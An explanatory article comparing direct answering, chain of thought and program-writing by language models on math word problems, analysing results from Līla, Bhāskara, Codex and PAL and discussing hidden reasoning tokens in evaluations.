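# Answer-Only and Program-Then-Execute Solving of Math Word Problems by Language Models

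## The two formats and where each can go wrong

A math word problem is a mathematical question posed mainly in ordinary language, such as how much money a school takes in from ticket sales or how fast two passing trains are moving. Software for solving such problems dates back to 1964, when Daniel Bobrow built STUDENT. Davis (2023) observed in *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* that almost all recent systems have a large language model at their core. A language model generates text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a few digits) at a time, computing each new token from the text so far.

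In the answer-only format, also called direct answering, the model outputs the final answer with no written steps before it. In the program-then-execute format, the model writes a program, usually in Python, and an interpreter, the software that runs the code, produces the answer. Comparisons of the two usually include chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes out its steps in ordinary language before giving the answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) defines a direct answer as output that contains only the answer. Even such an answer can take more than one token. In the paper's example, the model outputs 1854 as "185" followed by "4", with a new computation for each token.

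In either format, a solver must complete three stages. Formalisation turns the words of the problem into quantities and equations, planning settles which operations to carry out and in what order, and execution carries them out. The stages are easy to distinguish in a problem from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017). Two trains running in opposite directions pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds and pass each other in 23 seconds, and the task is to find the ratio of their speeds. Formalisation means naming the speeds x and y, writing the trains' lengths as 27x and 17y, and setting up the equation (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23. The plan is to multiply out, collect the x terms on one side and the y terms on the other, and read off the ratio. Execution gives 4x = 6y, so the ratio is 3/2.

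Much of the literature uses two stages. Sprague and colleagues count parsing a problem into equations as part of planning. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) separate "abstract formulation", which yields an expression, from "arithmetic computation", which yields its value. The finer division is useful because a model can misread the situation and then do sensible algebra, or read it correctly and choose a bad method.

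### The ticket problem in three formats

Tickets to a school play cost 6 dollars for students and 8 for adults, and 20 students and 12 adults buy them. How much money does the school take? The problem comes from Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022), in *Līla*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of about 134,000 mathematical questions with solutions in Python. Its makers also trained a model on it, Bhāskara, which has 2.7 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. Bhāskara's direct answer to the ticket problem was 48. Its program was this:

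```
a=20*6
b=12*8
c=a+b
answer=c
print(answer)
```

The interpreter printed 216, which is correct. A chain of thought for the same problem would be roughly "The students pay 20 × 6 = 120, the adults pay 12 × 8 = 96, and together they pay 216." It has the same formalisation and plan as the program, but the model itself has to calculate 120, 96 and 216, and an error in any of them makes the final answer wrong.

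| Format | Formalisation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Model, nothing written | Model, nothing written | Model, nothing written |
| Chain of thought | Model, in words | Model, in words | Model, in words |
| Program-then-execute | Model, in code | Model, in code | Interpreter |

Switching from a direct answer to a program lets the model write intermediate steps and has a machine do the arithmetic. If programs score higher, either change could be the reason, so a comparison of only these two formats is hard to interpret. Chain of thought adds the intermediate steps but leaves the arithmetic to the model, so including it helps separate the two effects.

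Several different errors could have produced the 48, and the output doesn't show which one did. The model may have multiplied the two ticket prices, 6 and 8, which would be a failure of formalisation or planning. It may instead have set up the right sum and made an arithmetic mistake, or produced a number that is merely typical of ticket problems. The correct program is weak evidence about the network that produced 48, because Davis describes Bhāskara as two variants, one that outputs answers and one that outputs Python.

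Programs fail too, and the interpreter catches only some of the failures. In another of Līla's examples, Jenny can carry 100 ounces to a recycling center that pays 10 cents a bottle and 3 cents a can. A bottle weighs 6 ounces and a can weighs 2. She takes 20 cans and as many bottles as she can carry. The cans weigh 40 ounces, which leaves room for 10 bottles, so she earns 160 cents. Bhāskara's program began by multiplying 20 by 6, the number of cans times the weight of a bottle. It kept multiplying the running total by other numbers, and its last step added an undefined variable, so Python stopped with an error. Without that variable, the program would have run and printed a large, meaningless number, because an interpreter cannot detect that the formalisation is wrong.

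Davis raises a different difficulty, with planning. The model usually writes the whole program before any of it runs, so the code has to handle whatever the numbers turn out to be. One problem in Davis's paper asks how high the water stands in a cylinder 8 centimeters across that holds 200 cubic centimeters of water, after someone sets a solid cube, 4 centimeters on a side, on the bottom. The water covers the cube, so its height is the combined volume, 264 cubic centimeters, divided by the area of the base, or about 5.25 centimeters. With 100 cubic centimeters of water, the top of the cube would stick out, and the solver would need a different formula. Someone working step by step can find out which case applies and solve only that one, but a program written all at once needs code for both cases or has to guess the right one.

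For tickets and water, this adds only a line or two of code. Davis's stronger example asks whether an irregular object fits through a round hole. The question is trivial if the object is very small or very large, but it can be extremely hard if the fit is tight. A general program has to include the hard case even when the actual numbers make it irrelevant. This objection applies only to writing the whole program before running any of it. In code-integrated reasoning, the model runs a piece of code, reads the result and then continues, so it can see the numbers before deciding which case to handle.

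### What a score leaves open

Researchers mostly score all three formats by comparing the final output with a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues require a numerical answer to match exactly, after small adjustments for notation. Under that rule, an answer of 215 to the ticket problem gets the same score as 48, although 215 almost certainly comes from a sound plan and a slip in addition. For programs, Mishra and colleagues run the code and score only its output, since many different programs solve the same problem correctly.

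Līla scores answers with F1, which gives partial credit for shared words by combining precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced). If the reference is "2 apples", the answers "2" and "apples" each have a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so both score two thirds, although only "2" answers the question. Mishra and colleagues concede that F1 probably overestimates performance and say they used it for lack of a better alternative.

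The larger problem is that an answer-only score combines all three stages, and a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a model cannot reason about the problems, although it is often interpreted that way. Cheng and colleagues test the stages separately. In their example, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. The ordinary question is how much Weng earned, and the answer is 10. In a computation question, the model gets no story and only has to find the value of 12 × (50/60). In an abstraction question, it gets the story but only has to give the expression. A symbolic version replaces the numbers with x and y, so the correct response is x × (y/60) and there is nothing to calculate. When models had to answer without written steps, they found the right expression more often than they correctly evaluated a given one.

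This design makes grading harder because expressions come in many equivalent forms. Cheng and colleagues used another language model to grade the symbolic expressions, and its verdicts agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 120. Also, a model's ability to write the expression when asked for it doesn't establish that it forms that expression when asked only for the number.

### A short reply can hide long reasoning

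Whether a response is answer-only depends on what the model generates before its answer, and the user may not see all of that. What the model generated and what the user saw began to differ in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its o1 models. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, identified the main novelty as "reasoning tokens", which OpenAI counts and bills as output but leaves out of the response.

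By late 2026 this is normal. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, includes a sample response with an empty reasoning field and one visible sentence giving the answer 12,231. This looks like direct answering, but the field is empty because Anthropic omits the reasoning text by default on its recent models, and the customer still pays for every reasoning token. So if a current model answers the ticket problem with only "216", it may well have produced a chain of thought that the user can't see.

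Asking for a short answer does not turn off a model's hidden reasoning, and several of the strongest models have no setting that does. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return an error if a request tries to disable thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a reasoning effort of "none". Some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, still let users turn hidden reasoning off.

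Evaluation software can obscure the difference further. One example is Inspect, a testing tool maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to its manual page, UK AISI's *Reasoning*, if a tester sets reasoning effort to "none" for Claude Fable 5.2, Inspect leaves the setting out of the request, so the tester gets no error and the model reasons as usual. Conversely, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may use no reasoning tokens on a prompt they treat as easy, even at a high effort setting. The setting is therefore poor evidence of whether a model reasoned. The number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI reports with each response, is better evidence.

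A proper test has to stop the model from producing any reasoning tokens, shown or hidden, before it answers. Researchers call this the no-CoT condition. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a report of experiments on competition problems, includes a prompt with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." For Anthropic's models, the experimenter also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue from there. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, combined prompts for each benchmark with constraints on the structure of the output. They treat the results as a lower bound, partly because a forced short answer may be unfamiliar to a model trained to reason first. A model can therefore fail under no-CoT conditions because the format is unfamiliar, as well as because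 of an error in any of the three stages.

### "Induction" and "synthesis"

Mishra and colleagues call direct answering "program induction" and writing code "program synthesis", which can confuse readers who have met the terms elsewhere. The terms come from research on program learning, where the task is to continue a pattern from examples. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a spreadsheet user who has turned January into "jan", February into "feb" and March into "mar", and wants the same for April. A synthesis network writes a program (take the first three letters and make them lowercase), and a computer runs it. An induction network outputs "apr" directly, character by character, without writing a program. Whatever rule it follows is latent, meaning that it exists only in the network's internal state.

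Devlin and colleagues stress that a system can run a written program on the user's examples and, if February does not come out as "feb", discard the program and look for another, but that it cannot do this with a latent rule. Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues (2016) had already complained in *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* that a mapping learned by an induction network is hard to interpret or verify. *Hierarchical Neural Program Synthesis* (2023) still describes induction methods as implicitly inducing programs to mimic the behavior shown to them.

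The analogy with word problems is loose. A word problem normally comes with no worked cases for testing a candidate program, so it lacks the check that made synthesis attractive to Devlin and colleagues. A program for the ticket problem that multiplied 20 by 8 and 12 by 6 would run without error and print the wrong answer, 232. Calling a direct answer "induction" also suggests that the model has some hidden program for the problem, which the answer alone cannot show.

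Ling and colleagues use "program induction" in yet another sense. They collected about 100,000 multiple-choice problems with rationales, which are solutions written out in words and formulas, and trained a network to generate sequences of instructions. Some instructions write a word of the rationale, and others calculate with a fixed set of operations, such as division or counting combinations. To find the chance of drawing two kings from a pack of cards, for instance, the instructions convert the word "52" into a number, compute the number of ways to choose 2 cards from 52 (1,326), and write that figure in the rationale. The training data contained the rationales but not the instructions, so the network had to infer the instructions, which is the "induction" in the paper's title.

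Software then executed each instruction as the network generated it. In Līla's vocabulary this would be closer to synthesis than to induction, since the software did the calculating. The system chose the right option out of five on 36.4% of the test problems. Networks that wrote rationales without any operations to execute scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing.

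## Līla: the same problems answered directly and by program

A year before Līla appeared, large language models were solving many word problems by writing Python. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) started from MathQA, a collection of word problems with multiple-choice options and short programs in a special notation. They translated the programs into Python and discarded the 45% of problems whose program did not produce the stated answer, which left 23,914. Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 33.4% of the test problems when the prompt contained four solved examples, and 81.2% after fine-tuning on examples of the task. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's many attempts was right, so these figures are generous. Austin and colleagues did not test direct answers, so their results cannot show whether writing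 programs helped.

### How Līla set up the comparison

Mishra and colleagues tested both formats on the same questions. They built Līla from 20 existing sources, which they divided into 44 sub-datasets, and attached at least one Python program to each of its 133,815 questions. Many questions have several programs in different styles, for a total of 358,769 programs. Some sources already had solutions in a formal notation, which they converted to Python with a set of rules. For example, volume(sphere, 3) became 4/3\*math.pi\*3\*\*3. They used pattern matching to produce programs for problems that came from templates. For many of the other datasets, they paid people with basic programming skills and high-school mathematics to write the programs.

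They then sorted the questions by mathematical subject, complexity of language, question format and background knowledge required. These four sortings have 23 categories in total, which the paper calls tasks. A question about a triangle counts under geometry and again under its language, format and background knowledge. Some tasks are therefore duplicates. "Advanced math" and "real-world knowledge" contain the same 746 questions, and every model has identical scores on both.

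Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters pretrained on both ordinary text and code. They made single-task versions, each trained on one of the 23 tasks, and a multi-task version, Bhāskara, trained on all of them. Each version has an answer-only form and a program-writing form. In-distribution tests use problems from the same datasets as the training problems. Out-of-distribution tests use different datasets that need the same skill. Mishra and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, of about 175 billion parameters each, by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 gave direct answers, and Codex, a related model for code, wrote programs.

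### Scores by subject

Averaged over all 23 tasks, Bhāskara had an in-distribution F1 score of 0.480 when it wrote programs and 0.252 when it answered directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Out-of-distribution, over the 18 tasks that have such a test, the averages were 0.448 and 0.268. Because the tasks overlap, it is better to average over the nine mathematical subjects. There, the in-distribution averages were 0.506 for programs and 0.217 for direct answers, and the out-of-distribution averages, over seven subjects, were 0.386 and 0.205.

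These are Bhāskara's scores in eight of the nine subjects:

| Subject | In-distribution, answer | In-distribution, program | Out-of-distribution, answer | Out-of-distribution, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic math | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Multiplication and division | 0.155 | 0.448 | 0.083 | 0.395 |
| Number theory | 0.129 | 0.358 | 0.190 | 0.293 |
| Algebra | 0.203 | 0.473 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
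| Geometry | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| Statistics | 0.115 | 0.947 | 0.179 | 0.164 |
| Calculus | 0.102 | 0.495 | 0.167 | 0.805 |
| Linear algebra | 0.240 | 0.808 | no test | no test |

The ninth, advanced math, has only an in-distribution test, on which programs scored 0.160 and direct answers 0.019.

In-distribution, programs beat direct answers in every mathematical subject except geometry, as Mishra and colleagues state. The gain ranges from about 0.10 in basic math to 0.83 in statistics. Out-of-distribution, their statement is wrong about three subjects, because programs win on geometry but lose on algebra and, very slightly, on statistics.

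The geometry result comes from a single dataset in each test, so the reversal may have little to do with geometry. All the in-distribution problems come from AMPS. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced AMPS to train models on the fundamentals, using Khan Academy exercises and Mathematica problems, and many of its questions are variations on a template. All the out-of-distribution problems come from MathQA, whose geometry questions are mostly short exercises on the area, perimeter or volume of a shape, with a minority set in a story about a field or a fence. The two sets differ in wording and in the kind of program they require, and either difference could change which format performs better.

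Some of MathQA's reference answers are also wrong. One geometry problem asks for the area of a rectangular parking space with an unpainted side of 9 feet and three painted sides that total 37 feet. The adjacent sides are 14 feet long, so the area is 126 square feet. The reference program adds 37 three times, then adds 10 and 4, and prints 125. Since that output counts as the right answer, a model that answered 126 would get no credit. Another problem asks for the area of an impossible triangle, with sides of 1, 2 and 7 meters, and its reference answer is 5.

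The single-task models give another reason to discount the three out-of-distribution exceptions:

| Subject, out-of-distribution | Single-task, answer | Single-task, program | Bhāskara, answer | Bhāskara, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| Geometry | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| Statistics | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.179 | 0.164 |

In all three subjects, the format that scores higher with the single-task models scores lower with Bhāskara. Eight of the twelve scores are below 0.06. At that level both formats have failed, so small differences between them mean little.

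Bhāskara may also have trained on some of the out-of-distribution datasets. Mishra and colleagues chose the held-out datasets separately for each task, so a dataset held out for one task can be training material for another. The two held-out algebra datasets, DRAW and Dolphin, are on the training list for "no external knowledge", and the held-out calculus and probability problems are on the training list for "math formulas". If Bhāskara trained on every task's training set, as the paper's description implies, its training included these datasets. That would help explain why its programs scored 0.805 on out-of-distribution calculus, compared with 0.334 for the single-task model's programs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Bhāskara's programs still scored 0.007 on out-of-distribution algebra.

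The single-task models avoid this problem, and their out-of-distribution averages are much closer, at 0.238 for programs and 0.177 for direct answers. So most of the advantage of programs disappeared when a small model was tested on a dataset it had not trained on. The advantage returned when Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the held-out data, which raised its F1 score to 80.0 out of 100 with programs but only to 28.4 with direct answers. With a fifth of that data, the scores were 66.3 and 15.8. The low scores on new datasets therefore seem to reflect a small model's difficulty with unfamiliar material, and they are poor evidence that programs are ill-suited to algebra or statistics.

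### Do the paper's tables agree?

Mishra and colleagues report scores by category and on each of the 44 sub-datasets. For GPT-3 and Codex, each category score is the mean of the scores on its datasets. Codex, for example, scored 0.210 on DRAW and 0.812 on Dolphin, which average to its out-of-distribution algebra score of 0.511.

The two tables differ on the fine-tuned models. On MathQA geometry, which is out-of-distribution, the dataset table gives a fine-tuned GPT-Neo 0.002 for direct answers and 0.000 for programs, while the category table gives the single-task models 0.025 and 0.021 and Bhāskara 0.105 and 0.250. The mismatch is smaller in-distribution. On AMPS geometry, the dataset table gives 0.263 for answers and 0.074 for programs, close to the category scores for both the single-task models and Bhāskara. Both tables therefore show the in-distribution exception for geometry, where direct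 answers score higher than programs, but only Bhāskara's scores show programs ahead out-of-distribution. Mishra and colleagues do not explain the difference between the tables.

The list of datasets under "complex language" must also be wrong. It is the same as the list under number theory, yet GPT-3 scored 0.356 on one category and 0.240 on the other, and the number theory scores match the list.

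Līla's data has changed since publication. In the benchmark's code repository, Mishra and colleagues mention "quality improvements since the paper" and keep the original files separately so that others can reproduce the published results. The project page now lists more than 140,000 questions. Scores on the current release are therefore not directly comparable with those in the paper.

### Where the gains came from

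Mishra and colleagues attribute the advantage of programs to two uses of Python, the simpler of which is as a calculator. In one of their examples, customers buy 1,346 ear muffs before December and 6,444 during December, and the question is how many they buy in all. Bhāskara's direct answer was 1346.0, the first number in the problem. Its program added the two numbers and printed 7790.0.

The other use is to call a library, a collection of ready-made functions. One problem asks for the determinant of a 3-by-3 matrix, a number computed from the matrix's entries. Bhāskara's direct answer was −8. Its program put the nine entries in an array, called NumPy's determinant function and printed 15, the correct value. Another problem asks for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, a measure of how much they differ. Computing it requires a logarithm for each of eight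 pairs of numbers. The direct answer was 0.36. The program passed both lists to an entropy function from SciPy and got the correct value, 0.5122.

A library function supplies the method as well as the arithmetic. The model has to match "determinant" to the right function, but it does not have to work out how to compute one. In such cases Python does most of the planning as well as the execution. This probably explains why the largest gains were in statistics and linear algebra, and it makes those gains weak evidence that Bhāskara understood the mathematics. The templates in AMPS would have helped too. Bhāskara's programs scored 0.947 on AMPS statistics problems and 0.164 on MathQA's probability problems, as one would expect if it had learned to match programs to templates.

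A year earlier, Austin and colleagues had found a corresponding weakness when they asked their 137-billion-parameter model to predict the output of short Python programs for given inputs. From the code alone it was right 16.4% of the time, and no prompt they tried raised this above 29%. These were general programming exercises, not word problems, but the results show that a large model of 2021 was poor at executing programs by itself.

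Programs helped little on questions that require no computation, where the program can do little more than print the answer. Līla's commonsense category has 24,677 questions but only 823 distinct programs, with an average length of 3, compared with about 48 for the whole benchmark. Five of the seven in-distribution datasets in basic math test commonsense facts of this kind, such as how often an event usually happens, and GPT-Neo has exactly the same score in both formats on all five. On addsub, a basic math dataset of addition and subtraction problems, direct answers scored 0.116 and programs 0.797. So the narrow gap in basic math is partly a result of how Mishra and colleagues filled the category, and it doesn't show that a small model could add reliably without Python.

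The amount of language in a problem mattered more. On in-distribution questions with no ordinary language, such as a bare expression to simplify, Bhāskara scored 0.140 with direct answers and 0.703 with programs. The scores were 0.332 and 0.433 on questions in simple language, and 0.215 and 0.288 on questions in complex language. The gain from programs on word problems was therefore about 0.1 or less, smaller than the average gain of 0.228 over all tasks. The pattern was less clear on out-of-distribution questions, where the gain for complex language was 0.298.

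Individual datasets show a similar pattern. On AMPS algebra, whose problems are mostly symbolic, GPT-Neo scored 0.100 with direct answers and 0.902 with programs. On simuleq, which contains word problems that lead to simultaneous equations, it scored 0.074 with direct answers and 0.010 with programs. The model can nearly copy a symbolic problem into Python, but it has to formalize a word problem first.

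### Programs that did not run

About 10% of Bhāskara's in-distribution programs failed to run. Of these failures, 86% were syntax errors, where the text was not valid Python. Often the model had reached its output limit before finishing the program, or had written something like "2+3=5", which Python does not accept as an instruction. Another 7% were name errors, like the undefined variable in the recycling problem, and 1% were type errors, where the program applied an operation to the wrong kind of data.

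Codex made name errors too. One problem asked for the sum of two polynomials in x, which SymPy, a Python library for algebra, can simplify in one step. Codex imported the right function and copied both polynomials correctly but did not define x as a symbol, so the program stopped. The formalization and plan were sound, and one more line would have fixed the code.

Most of Bhāskara's lost score came from programs that ran but printed a wrong answer, rather than from failures like these. If every program that failed had been correct, its average score would have risen by roughly 0.10, from 0.48 to 0.58.

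### GPT-3 and Codex

The gap is similar for the two large models. Codex, writing programs, averaged 0.604 in-distribution and 0.586 out-of-distribution, while GPT-3, answering directly, averaged 0.384 on both. Codex was far ahead in calculus (0.930 to 0.231) and linear algebra (0.692 to 0.127). But GPT-3 was ahead when the prompt contained one solved example or none. Bhāskara's programs also beat GPT-3's direct answers on average, 0.480 to 0.384, although GPT-3 is about 65 times larger.

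But GPT-3 and Codex were trained differently, so the gap between their scores reflects both the format and the model. Mishra and colleagues did not report scores for Codex answering directly or for GPT-3 writing programs, either of which would have helped to separate the two effects. They also point out that Codex's training data is not public, so it may include some of the benchmark's problems. Later researchers ran Codex in several formats, including chain of thought. Bhāskara is a better comparison because both of its versions started from the same network, although the version that wrote programs was trained on worked solutions and the answer-only version was trained only on final answers.

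The scores of GPT-3 and Codex are also imprecise. To save money, Mishra and colleagues tested them on only 100 examples, while they tested the fine-tuned models on the full test set. With 100 problems, a score near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.1. That is larger than the gap between GPT-3 and Codex in basic math, or in out-of-distribution statistics, where GPT-3 scored 0.210 and Codex scored 0.200.

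Some of Codex's scores are too inconsistent to reflect its mathematical ability. On asdiv, a set of elementary word problems, it scored 0.022, while GPT-3 scored 0.737. Yet Codex scored 1.000 on singleop and 0.990 on multiarith, which are also sets of elementary arithmetic problems. The most likely cause is that Codex's asdiv answers were in a different format from the reference answers. Without asdiv, Codex's in-distribution score for multiplication and division would rise from 0.691 to about 0.80.

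The same doubt applies to geometry. Codex scored 0.000 on AMPS geometry, where GPT-3 scored 0.283. F1 gives partial credit, so a score of zero means that the output of Codex's programs had essentially no overlap with the reference answers. That could happen if the programs crashed or printed the answers in the wrong form. On MathQA geometry, Codex scored 0.250 and GPT-3 scored 0.120. Programs therefore score lower than direct answers on AMPS and higher on MathQA, both with the large models and with Bhāskara, which suggests that the reversal comes from the datasets rather than the model.

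## Adding written steps as a third format, from 2022 to current models

In Līla, GPT-3 answered directly and Codex wrote programs, so the gap between them could have come from the format or the model. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by comparing all three formats on Codex alone. PAL stands for "program-aided language models", the paper's method of prompting a model to write programs.

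### How PAL works

PAL relies on few-shot prompting. Researchers had already written chain-of-thought prompts, in which each solved example contains a question, some steps in words and a final answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. The worked solution finds that the cans hold 6 balls and then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. Gao and colleagues kept the question and turned the solution into Python, along these lines:

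```
# what Roger has at first
tennis_balls = 5
# what the new cans add
bought_balls = 2 * 3
# both amounts together
answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls
```

The lines that begin with # are comments in ordinary language, which Python ignores. The example contains no computed results, so neither 6 nor 11 appears in it. After several such examples, the prompt gives a new question, and Codex continues the pattern by writing a program. A Python interpreter then runs the program and returns the answer.

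The comments brought no further gain on word problems, so Gao and colleagues dropped them and kept only descriptive variable names such as "bought_balls". They ran each program once, after Codex finished writing it. They noted that a system could instead run the code in pieces and feed the results back to the model, but they left this out for simplicity. A very similar method, Program of Thoughts, appeared shortly afterwards.

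### Scores on one-step and multi-step problems

The table gives the percentage of problems that Codex solved in each format. The chain-of-thought and PAL prompts used the same solved questions, so the choice of examples does not explain the differences between those two columns. Gao and colleagues took the direct scores from an earlier paper on chain of thought.

| Problem set | Problems | Direct | Chain of thought | PAL |
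|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 562 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 94.6 |
| AddSub | 395 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 92.5 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 86.8 | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| ASDiv | 2,096 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 44.0 | 95.9 | 99.2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 1,319 | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |

Written steps did not help on one-step problems, which have no intermediate result to write down. A typical SingleOp problem is to find the total after adding 7 bottle caps to a box that holds 7. An AddSub problem is to find how many roses Mary added to a vase that held 6 and now holds 16. Codex solved slightly more of these problems by answering directly than with chain of thought. Programs beat direct answers by only about 1.5 points on each set, or eight problems in SingleOp and six in AddSub.

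Model size affects how much a model needs Python. On Līla's version of AddSub, the much smaller GPT-Neo needed it to add and subtract, while Codex mostly did not. Codex also scored 79.6% on ASDiv by writing programs, which supports the suspicion that its near-zero score on that set in Līla was a formatting artifact.

MultiArith problems are only a little longer. In one, a school cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, 9 students want fruit, and the question is how many apples are left over. The solution is 42 + 7 = 49 and then 49 − 9 = 40. Codex solved 44.0% of the set with direct answers and 95.9% with chain of thought. If it got each step right about 92% of the time without writing out the steps, as on the one-step sets, and the errors were independent, it would solve about 85% of two-step problems, far more than 44.0%. Harder wording can't be the main cause, because the same model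 solved nearly all of these problems when it wrote out the steps. Codex seems to have trouble using the result of one step in the next without writing it down.

GSM8K's grade-school problems are longer, averaging 47 words compared with 21 in SingleOp. Accuracy with direct answers fell to 19.7% on GSM8K. Written steps raised it by 46 points, and having an interpreter do the arithmetic added another 6.

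On ASDiv and SVAMP, by contrast, all three formats scored between 70% and 80%. Many of their problems need one easy calculation. For example, one SVAMP problem asks for the price of a 76-dollar pack of DVDs after a 25-dollar discount. Codex probably lost most of its points on such sets by misreading the problem, and the model has to read the problem itself in every format.

The 6-point lead of programs on GSM8K also shrank to 2.4 points when Gao and colleagues drew 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Chain of thought rose to 78.0% and PAL to 80.4%. Arithmetic slips tend to produce a different wrong number each time, so a vote cancels many of them. In earlier work, adding a calculator to Codex's chains of thought had raised its GSM8K score by only 2.3 points. About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which leaves a calculator little to correct.

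### Large numbers

Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard to see what happens when the arithmetic is difficult. They took the GSM8K test questions and replaced one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. Direct answers dropped to 5.0% and chain of thought to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2%. The lead of programs over chain of thought grew from 6 points to 38. (Elsewhere in the paper the chain-of-thought score is 20.1% or 23.3%, a difference too small to matter here.)

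On one altered problem, Codex set up the right calculation but got the final subtraction wrong. The task is to find the number of yellow cars in a bumper car rink that has 75 cars in total, including some red cars, 2 fewer green cars than red, and 3 times as many blue cars as green. With 12 red cars, Codex found the correct answer, 23. With 9,318,738 red cars, its chain of thought correctly worked out 9,318,736 green and 27,956,208 blue cars, but it gave the final answer as −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

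Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of Codex's chain-of-thought solutions, with and without the large number. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, and they concluded that Codex mainly failed at arithmetic. They were somewhat generous in judging which pairs matched. In a pair about contact lenses that they marked as identical, the original solution ignored a 10% discount that the large-number solution applied. But their main conclusion is plausible, and using large numbers in the prompt's solved examples raised chain of thought's score only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

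The rink problem also shows a weakness of the test. Changing one number at random can make a story absurd, and a solver pointing out that a rink can't have minus 46 million yellow cars would get no credit.

Another weakness is that Codex's own programs supplied about 96% of the reference answers. For each GSM8K problem that PAL had solved, Gao and colleagues put the new number into Codex's program and ran it again. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one gave the original answer, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. A program that had reached the original answer by luck would have produced a wrong reference answer, and Codex could have earned credit by repeating the same mistake. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs and found all of them correct, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%. Even an 11% error rate would be much too low to explain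 a 38-point lead.

PAL's accuracy was 11 points lower on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K. An interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single-digit ones, so the loss must come from the programs that Codex wrote or from faulty reference answers.

### Taking the interpreter away

Programs might score higher because Codex plans better in code, or because the interpreter calculates better than Codex does. Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with two changes to the prompt. In one, each solved example contained a program followed by its final answer, so Codex had to write a program and then simulate its execution to state the output. In the other, the program was a single expression, such as "return 5 + 2 + 2", which the interpreter evaluated.

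| What Codex wrote | What did the calculating | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Codex | 19.7 |
| Full program, then its output | Codex | 23.2 |
| One-line expression | Interpreter | 47.8 |
| Chain of thought | Codex | 65.6 |
| Full program | Interpreter | 72.0 |

Without the interpreter, the score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, only 3.5 points above the score for answering directly. Codex presumably wrote much the same programs in both cases, since the examples differed only in the answer at the end. It could write a correct program far more often than it could work out the program's result itself.

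This result seems odd because Codex also did its own calculating with chain of thought, and solved 65.6%. The tennis ball example suggests a reason. The solution in words contains the number 6, which the model can read when it takes the next step, whereas the program contains only 2 * 3. By the last line of the program, Codex has to work out every step at once, much as it does when it answers directly. Codex could carry out many plans when it wrote down each value along the way, so Gao and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that language models of the time were good at planning a solution but "still incapable of executing" it. Later studies used tighter controls to separate writing a program from running it.

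The one-line programs scored 47.8%, which is 28 points above direct prompting, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as having fallen to the level of direct prompting. The model doesn't write separate steps in either format, but it writes an expression in a one-line program and only the expression's value in direct prompting. The model did much better at writing the expression, which agrees with the later finding of Cheng and colleagues that models without written steps set up expressions better than they evaluate them. The comparison is rough, since even an expression like 23 − 5 × 3 lays out part of the plan in order.

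Going from direct answers to full programs raised the score by 52 points, but the interpreter's share of that gain depends on which change comes first. Adding the interpreter first, with one-line programs, raises the score by 28 points, and separating the steps then adds 24. Adding written steps first, as chain of thought, raises it by 46 points, and switching to an executed program then adds only 6. The gains overlap because, with either change, the model no longer has to do several calculations at once without writing anything down.

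The benefit of programs also depends partly on how the model writes them. When Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names in the prompt with single letters, the GSM8K score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain of thought in that comparison. Adding comments to explain the letters raised it to 69.0%. An interpreter treats "d = b * c" and "money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost" alike, so the names must have helped Codex with formalisation, by helping it keep track of what each quantity meant.

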